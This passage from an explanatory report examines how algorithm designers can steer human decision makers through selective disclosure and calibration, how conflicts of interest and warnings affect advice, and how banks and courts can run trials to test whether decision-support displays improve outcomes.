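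A person who notices the manipulation can correct for it. Suppose a judge always wants twice the odds that the designer thinks right. When the true figure is 50%, a judge who sees it chooses 67%. The designer responds by showing 33%, and the judge doubles those odds and chooses 50%. The judge then works out that 33% means 50% and chooses 67% again, so the designer shows 20%, and later 11%. Eventually, nearly every defendant gets a figure close to zero, and the judge learns almost nothing from the figures.

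If both sides anticipate each other from the start, the designer can credibly communicate only ranges. Xu and Dean show this by adapting a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Suppose a customer's ideal credit limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 dollars, but the officer wants to set it 10,000 dollars higher than the designer does. The most informative system that can last has two messages, "below 70,000" and "above 70,000", and the officer responds with a limit of 45,000 or 95,000 dollars. If the customer's ideal limit is exactly 70,000 dollars, both responses are equally far from it, so the designer has no reason to send the wrong message. If the gap were 25,000 dollars or more, the officer would learn nothing from any message.

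### When more information or a human in the loop does harm

An organisation can also take some decisions away from the person. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when it should do this if the person has useful private information but different payoffs from the organisation's. An example is the loan officer who fears an inquiry and so lends only when the chance of repayment is above 89%, while the bank's threshold is 80%.

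Suppose the algorithm's assessment is 90%, and the officer phones the applicant's employer before deciding. The officer's impression from the call, good or bad, is correct 60% of the time in one version of the example and 80% in another.

| Officer's call | Chance of repayment after a bad call | Officer's decision after a bad call | Bank's preferred decision | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
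| No call | – | Lends without calling | Lend | $500 |
| Correct 60% of the time | 86% | Refuse | Lend | $380 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 69% | Refuse | Refuse | $640 |

The officer therefore serves the bank worse with a little private information than with none. Xu proves that leaving the decision to the person helps only if their information could lead them to choose either action and the organisation would agree with the choice in each case.

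A more informative algorithm can also do harm. Suppose the call is correct 80% of the time and every applicant appears to have a 70% chance of repaying. A good call raises that to 90%, so the officer lends, and the bank earns an average of 320 dollars per application. The bank then adds an algorithm that splits the applicants into two equal groups, with repayment chances of 60% and 80%. The bank earns 480 dollars per application in the better group. But in the other group, a good call raises the chance only to 86%, so the officer refuses everyone, and the overall average falls to 240 dollars.

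The bank would do better with an algorithm that never gives an assessment below about 67%, the lowest at which this officer still follows a good call. Xu finds that in such cases the best algorithm is as informative as possible in one direction and less informative in the other.

These results show that harm is possible but don't show how often it happens. They also assume that the officer reasons perfectly and that the bank knows the officer's payoffs and the quality of the private information. A bank that knows this much might do better to remove the officer's fear of an inquiry.

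### Distorting confidence within an allowed error

A designer can steer a decision maker even with an algorithm that passes a calibration check. The prosecutor's two results, which imply a 50% and a 0% chance of guilt, are perfectly calibrated. If an auditor tolerates a small calibration error, the designer can steer the decision maker even further.

In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a designer would use that tolerance when people take predictions at face value. They measure the error as the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies. If the designer's payoff depends only on how people respond to the predictions, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately.

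The software vendor can benefit from even a tiny error. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants have a 75% chance of repaying, but the software shows 80% for them and the correct figure for everyone else. The error averages only one percentage point across all 100 applicants, yet the officer lends to all 20, and the bank loses an average of 250 dollars on each of those loans.

This pattern doesn't prove that the designer intended it. Feng and Tang point out that ordinary neural networks are often overconfident at both extremes. The bank's most useful check is whether applicants shown just above its cut-off repay as often as the screen implies, since small distortions there change decisions.

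### Learning a person's weak points

To steer someone efficiently, a designer has to know how they respond to evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* shows how to learn this from their decisions alone. The prosecutor starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps until the judge acquits, then returns to the last step that worked and continues in much smaller steps. The prosecutor approaches the limit from the strong side because evidence that is slightly too weak loses every conviction, while evidence that is slightly too strong loses only a few.

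The prosecutor's total loss from not knowing the judge's bias at the start grows very slowly, in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of rounds. With logarithms to base 2, log log T is about 3.3 after a thousand rounds and 4.3 after a million. The paper also proves that no method can make the loss grow more slowly. The same method could help a well-meaning designer correct someone's under-response.

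People who know that a system is learning from them might pretend to be harder to persuade, to get better evidence later. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study this possibility when the designer doesn't know what the person initially believes. Their example is a language-model platform that charges by the amount of text it processes, so it always wants the customer to continue, but the customer wants to continue only if the model is likely to succeed.

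Li and Lin's algorithm waits before using what it has learned, so that customers don't gain by pretending to be sceptical. A customer who pretends gives up useful answers now for a benefit that comes much later. If the customer values each round 10% less than the one before, a 100-dollar benefit 50 rounds away is worth only about 50 cents today. The algorithm then makes its messages slightly more persuasive than its estimate requires, to allow for error.

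The result depends on the customer being impatient. A bank that buys software for hundreds of officers can probably plan further ahead than any one of them, so it is better able to resist.

### Steering people for their own good

Some researchers argue that steering people is justified when it improves their decisions and leaves them free to choose. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) applied this idea in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*. Their system, X-Selector, predicts how each combination of explanations would affect the user's decision, then shows the one likely to bring that decision closest to the AI's suggestion. Their results suggest that X-Selector can improve performance when the AI is accurate.

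In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), the same researchers reanalysed a related experiment. A robot helped 51 people trade a stock over 45 simulated days, and stressed selected explanations with a higher voice, arm movements and lights. The 16 people whose trades were closest to the AI's suggestions earned the most. Another 10 traded cautiously and came second, while 14 followed the suggestions too late and did worse. The remaining 11 traded against the AI at first and did worst.

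This is weak evidence for steering. The researchers grouped people by how they traded, and the AI's strategy was better than most participants', so people who traded like the AI were bound to do well. The analysis also can't show whether the robot's emphasis caused anyone to follow or resist the AI, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the AI performs badly.

The best argument for steering is that designers can't avoid influencing people. A screen has room for only some of the facts, and one of them has to come first. If a designer knows that officers discount good scores, choosing a display that makes this mistake worse is hardly more respectful than choosing one that reduces it. But reasons chosen to persuade no longer help the officer tell right advice from wrong.

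Three conditions help distinguish acceptable assistance from manipulation: the designer publishes the disclosure rule, the screen shows nothing false, and the decision maker can ask for the full information.

| Display | Public rule | Nothing false | Full information on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor's selective investigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| 94% shown when the truth is 80% | No | No | No |
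| Reasons chosen to persuade | Only if the designer admits it | Yes, if each reason is true | Only if the designer offers the other reasons |
| "Yes" or "no" at a published cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the officer can open the score |

A public rule makes false figures pointless. A manager who knows that 94% means 80% will convert it back, just as the fact-checkers would have learned to discount exaggerated scores. But the prosecutor's investigation is public and truthful, and the judge is still no better off than without it.

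The right to ask for more evidence protects the judge. If the judge could demand a complete investigation, convictions would fall from 60 to 30. But this right is useless if the prosecutor never gathered the evidence, so a designer should also say which available checks the system leaves out.

Full information can lead to worse decisions when the designer and the decision maker share the same aims. The loan specialists in the earlier experiment made better decisions when they saw a "yes" or "no" than when they saw the exact percentage, and the most overconfident people may be the most likely to open the score. These are reasons to put the score behind a click and measure what happens when people use it, but not to hide it completely.

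### Disclosing the conflict of interest

A common remedy is to tell people that their adviser has something to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make matters worse. Students estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from a distance. Their advisers, also students, could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were too high. The detailed results are in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

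| | Shared interests | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held 18.16 dollars on average. When advisers knew that the estimators would learn of the conflict of interest, they raised their advice by another 4 dollars. Estimators discounted the advice by only about 2.50 dollars more, so disclosure left them less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Their *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms further.

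Hidden conflicts did no harm by this measure, but only because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice partly corrected their mistake. A second experiment in the dissertation avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judged more accurately. Advice averaged about $204,000 when interests were shared, $236,000 when a conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. Disclosure affected participants' earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

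*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the estimators' side of the coin experiment online, using simulated advice based on the original averages. Estimates differed from what well-informed advisers believed by $4.85 when the conflict of interest was hidden and $6.49 when it was disclosed. But the people who learned of the conflict also received more inflated advice, so the difference doesn't show that disclosure itself misled them. Disclosure helped when people could also consult an unbiased adviser, because they then had something better to rely on than their own guesses.

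Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

If loan officers become more sceptical of a vendor's scores after learning about its fee, and the vendor tunes its software to maximise lending, the tuning will favour higher scores to offset that scepticism. A bank that discloses the fee should therefore also get a second score from a source with no stake in the loan.

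### Warnings and oversight duties

Courts and lawmakers have tried to make people more careful with algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because the court had used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis could not challenge how COMPAS had produced the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use such scores if the judges receive written warnings and do not rely on the scores alone, as Citron describes in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*. A ProPublica report raised doubts that judges could follow these instructions, since a high score will make leniency less likely even if it isn't supposed to decide the sentence.

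*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports an experiment that supports those doubts. The warnings changed participants' estimates of a defendant's risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference. A warning that is the same for every score doesn't indicate which scores are wrong.

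Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties to such systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

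Xu, citing the 2021 draft, reads Article 14 as requiring a person to make every decision, which would sometimes make decisions worse. The text doesn't require this, since people can oversee a system effectively without deciding each case. But a bank might still comply by sending every application to an officer. For applicants assessed at 90%, an officer who has the less reliable phone call and fears inquiries would cost the bank 120 dollars per application. If the same officer didn't fear inquiries, they would lend to all of these applicants, and the bank would lose nothing.

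## Testing whether a display improves decisions

The warnings about risk scores in the bail experiment did not change participants' decisions, even though they looked sensible. Any display can fail in the same way, so a bank should test a display in a trial before relying on it.

### Designing the trial

The main outcome should be the quality of the decisions, scored with the bank's own payoffs, rather than how much officers trust the algorithm or how often they follow it. Even accuracy can mislead, because it gives every error the same weight. If a new display leads officers to approve eight more good loans and four more bad ones in every 100 applications, accuracy rises by four points, but the bank gains 8,000 dollars on the good loans and loses 16,000 on the bad ones. The bank should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

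Three groups of officers are enough: one without the algorithm, one with the current display and one with the new display. The bank should also score the algorithm's own recommendations on the same applications, which takes no extra officers. Otherwise it may consider a display successful for raising officers' accuracy from 70% to 75% when the algorithm alone would have reached 82%. A bank with dozens of candidate displays can first narrow them down by predicting their effects, as the fact-checking researchers did.

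Officers need a well-defined decision problem, and their pay should rise and fall with the bank's payoffs. For example, the bank could add 10 cents to an officer's bonus for each repaid loan and deduct 40 cents for each default.

The bank should randomly assign officers to displays, because those who volunteer for a new display probably differ from their colleagues. It should also name its main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes and the display affects none of them, it still has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level.

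### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose officers are right 60% of the time with the current display, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 64%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement is real. The number of decisions needed in each group, or arm, is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.23)}{0.04^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

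where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Detecting half the improvement would take about four times as many decisions.

This formula assumes that decisions are independent, but some officers are better than others, so decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. If each officer makes m decisions and the correlation between an officer's decisions is ρ, the bank has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45, so the trial needs about 5,650 decisions, or 188 officers, in each arm.

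Asking each officer for more decisions only slightly reduces the number of officers the bank needs. With 100 decisions each, it would still need about 137 officers per arm, and no number of decisions would bring that below 115. Having every officer use both displays would reduce the number far more, because differences in skill then cancel out. If each officer made 15 decisions with each display, the bank would need about 146 officers in total. This assumes that the new display helps everyone about equally and that using one display doesn't affect decisions made with the other.

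Measuring a display's effect on separate groups of applicants requires more data. A group that makes up a fifth of applications accounts for only a fifth of the decisions, so a trial of this size can suggest that the display harms that group but will rarely show conclusively whether it does.

### People change during a trial

Officers' experience with a display often does affect their later decisions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They define four effects, which these invented figures for the tenth week of a trial illustrate:

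| Officers | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had the display | 60% |
| Get it for the first time in week 10 | 66% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 62% |
| Had it for nine weeks, then lost it | 57% |

The immediate effect is the 6-point gain for first-time users. The habituation effect, the difference between long-time and first-time users, is −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 2 points the bank would gain by week 10 if every officer had the display from the start. A test of first-time users alone would overstate that gain threefold. The skilling effect, the difference between officers who lose the display and those who never had it, is −3 points.

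These figures don't show why the benefit shrank. Officers may have started to follow every recommendation or to ignore them all, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. If a display does harm at first and helps later, officers probably need practice before they use it on real applications.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the display throughout, some never to have it, some to gain it at different times and some to lose it at different times. They call this a stepped double wedge design.

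A common alternative is to randomise each decision separately, but this gives biased results when habits build up. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and officers who see it in every case become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Suppose also that officers who see it in half their cases develop half the habit, so they follow it 10 points less often than they would after a full launch. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of a yes-or-no decision, each extra point of adherence adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because following the algorithm is right 80% of the time and going against it is right 20% of the time. The trial would therefore understate the long-run benefit by 6 points. If officers instead followed the algorithm less as they saw more of its mistakes, the trial would overstate the benefit.

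The double wedge removes this bias but needs more people. In simulations of the growing habit where full exposure raised adherence by 20 points, it needed at least 175 people to give more accurate estimates than randomising decisions. Where full exposure raised adherence by 5 points, it needed about 3,700. A bank that has few officers and wants only the global effect should show each officer the display throughout the trial or not at all.

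Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a trial's design can change how people respond to the algorithm. A judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it to stay consistent. A judge who gets too many high-risk alerts may stop acting on them, and one who sees the algorithm make mistakes may stop trusting it.

In one example, two identical judges become more responsive to the algorithm as they see more of its scores. Suppose that seeing every score makes each judge 40 percentage points more likely to follow the algorithm when they disagree with it, and that the algorithm's detention rate would be 20 points higher than theirs. The estimated effect on detention will then be 4 points larger in a trial where one judge always sees the score and the other never does than in a trial where both see it half the time.

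### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

As in the earlier study of bail decisions, researchers who test a display in court can count wrong releases but not wrong detentions, because they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offered a way round this problem. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history. They gave the assessment to the judge only if the case number was even. The assessment came with a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to set cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) published early results for 1,891 people in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

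Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare mistakes in such a trial. Because chance made the two groups alike, the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be setting unnecessary bail for fewer of them. The rise in right releases therefore equals the fall in unnecessary bail, even though nobody knows which bail decisions were unnecessary. If an unnecessary bail is ℓ times as bad as a wrong release, then

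$$\text{change in harm}=\text{change in wrong releases}-\ell\times\text{change in right releases}$$

The method requires that seeing the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The early counts for new crimes show how it works:

| | Assessment hidden (943 cases) | Assessment shown (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
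| Released, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

Wrong releases fell by 1.1 points and unnecessary bail by 0.7, so mistakes fell by just under 2 points in total. This could easily be chance, because a simple comparison of the two groups gives a 95% interval from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5 or 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the details of each case and also found no significant change in mistakes, whether they looked at new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

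But the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the assessment was shown and 69.9% when it was hidden, so researchers who measured only adherence would have called the assessment a success.

The algorithm decided no cases alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how well it would have done. The only outcomes they were missing were for the 7% to 9% of cases where the algorithm recommended release and the judge set bail. Whatever those defendants would have done if released, the algorithm alone would have set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. So would Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same facts. The best rule they found was to show the assessment only for defendants with high scores on every risk, and it would have reduced mistakes by just 1 point or so.

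These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the assessment made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

Raji and Liu also object that only one judge took part, and that judge saw the assessment in about half the cases. Imai and colleagues had found no sign that one case affected the next. But they tested this by shuffling the order of the cases while keeping the share with an assessment the same, so they couldn't detect a habit that depends on how often the judge sees the assessment. Raji and Liu simulated several judges with such habits on the Dane County data. Depending on how they divided the cases among the judges, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu assumed that judges form these habits, so their simulation can't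 show that the real judge did.

The county ended randomization before the full results were in. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers were still collecting outcomes, which they planned to follow for two years after each case.

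The effect on decisions was clearer in a larger trial in Utah. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the assessment, and seeing it made them more lenient. They released 23.6% of defendants without bail when they saw the assessment and 18.3% when they did not.

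Under the Dane County method, the published Utah figures imply that showing the assessment leads to about 8 more wrong releases and about 44 fewer unnecessary bail decisions per 1,000 cases. Showing it is therefore better unless a wrong release is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision.

This calculation counts bail as right for everyone who would have offended if released, although some of them will offend anyway. Imai and colleagues therefore consider what each defendant would do under either decision. Bail may stop one person from offending, make no difference to another and cause a third person to offend. The researchers can estimate the average value of the judges' decisions without knowing how common each type is, provided that the harm assigned to what happened and the harm assigned to what would have happened otherwise are simply added together. Their estimates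 also assume that nothing outside their data affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, which is plausible because they had the files that the judges saw. Whether showing the assessment helps then depends on how much harm one assigns to bail, to crime and to regret over a decision that turns out to be unnecessary. The case for showing it generally gets stronger as one assigns more harm to bail.

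A bank has an easier task, because a refusal earns nothing whether or not the applicant would have repaid. It can compare average profit per application across arms.

### Patients who consulted a chatbot first

A trial can also show that advice changes decisions without showing whether it improves them. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied advice that reached physicians through their patients. The study covered over 10,000 visits to a public hospital in China and randomized which patients could use a chatbot before their appointment.

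The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. It did the same for antibiotics in only 7.8% of mentions and added a caution in 87.6%. The researchers link this difference to developers' fear of being held liable for advice about medication.

Physicians' decisions changed in the same direction. The share of patients who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending stayed about the same. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who said they were open to patients' input.

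Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If access made no difference to the others, the chatbot reduced prescriptions among those who used it by 4.6 divided by 0.17, or about 27 points. A designer should allow for low use when planning a trial. If 17% of officers open a new display, its average effect across all officers is 17% of its effect on those who open it, and the bank needs about 35 times as many decisions to detect that effect as it would if every officer opened the display.

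Chen and colleagues also tested whether physicians changed their general habits. They randomly divided the physicians into two groups and offered the chatbot to half of the first group's patients and none of the second group's. Patients without access received similar care in both groups, so there was no sign that physicians' habits had changed. But only about one in twelve patients in the first group used the chatbot, and physicians might respond differently if most patients did.

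Nobody checked which prescriptions or tests these patients needed. Fewer antibiotics may mean less overtreatment, but some patients may have missed a drug that would have helped. Patients with access also reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow their physician's advice. Chen and colleagues do not judge whether the overall effect was good or bad.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

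To judge treatment decisions, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the algorithm. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five experts rated every possible treatment before the experiment began. Physicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by adjusting fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

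Using the records of 6,928 past patients, the researchers estimated that the AI's recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but that this advantage shrank or disappeared in several kinds of complex case. They then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays and hid the advice in one randomly chosen case.

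| Display | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. No display differed significantly from having no advice, so the 9-point gain with the recommendation could be due to chance. Still, these physicians did far better than they would have by copying the advice.

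Part of the explanation is that physicians used poor advice as a starting point. The system arranged treatments on a grid by amount of fluid and vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, and those neighbours were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. When the recommendation was good, they chose a neighbour 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. The increase under poor advice is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes is.

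Physicians also followed some bad advice. Seeing a recommendation made them more likely to choose the recommended treatment, and this effect was not clearly smaller when the advice was bad.

Testing the software alone on these cases would have suggested that the recommendation would make decisions worse. Recording only whether physicians followed it would also have been misleading, because that would have counted an adjusted treatment as an override. Sivaraman and colleagues found the pattern by recording how far each decision was from the recommendation. A bank could do the same for repayment plans, since an officer may keep the recommended plan but change the size of the instalments.

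### What to watch after launch

A trial may last a few weeks, but officers will use the display for years. The bank should keep a small, randomly chosen group of officers on the old display, so that it can separate the effects of the new display from those of changes in the economy or in who applies.

A falling override rate can be an early sign that officers are checking the algorithm's recommendations less carefully, but it may also mean that the algorithm has improved. To find out which, the bank can tell officers that it will mix in past applications that the algorithm got wrong, and then track how many of these mistakes they catch. If they used to catch six in ten and now catch three, they are probably checking less carefully.

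Faster decisions are also ambiguous. Officers should save time on clear cases, where their own information is unlikely to change the decision. It is more worrying if they also speed up on applications close to the cut-off, where a phone call or a letter could change the decision.

The bank should also check whether overrides still improve on the algorithm's advice. When officers lend against a recommendation to refuse, the loans are worthwhile only if more than 80% of the borrowers repay. If 85 out of 100 such borrowers repay, the true rate could be from about 77% to 91%, so the bank may need to combine several months of overrides to reach a conclusion. To check refusals that went against the algorithm's advice, the bank could approve a small random share of those applications. If more than 80% of those borrowers repay, the officers' refusals are costing the bank money.
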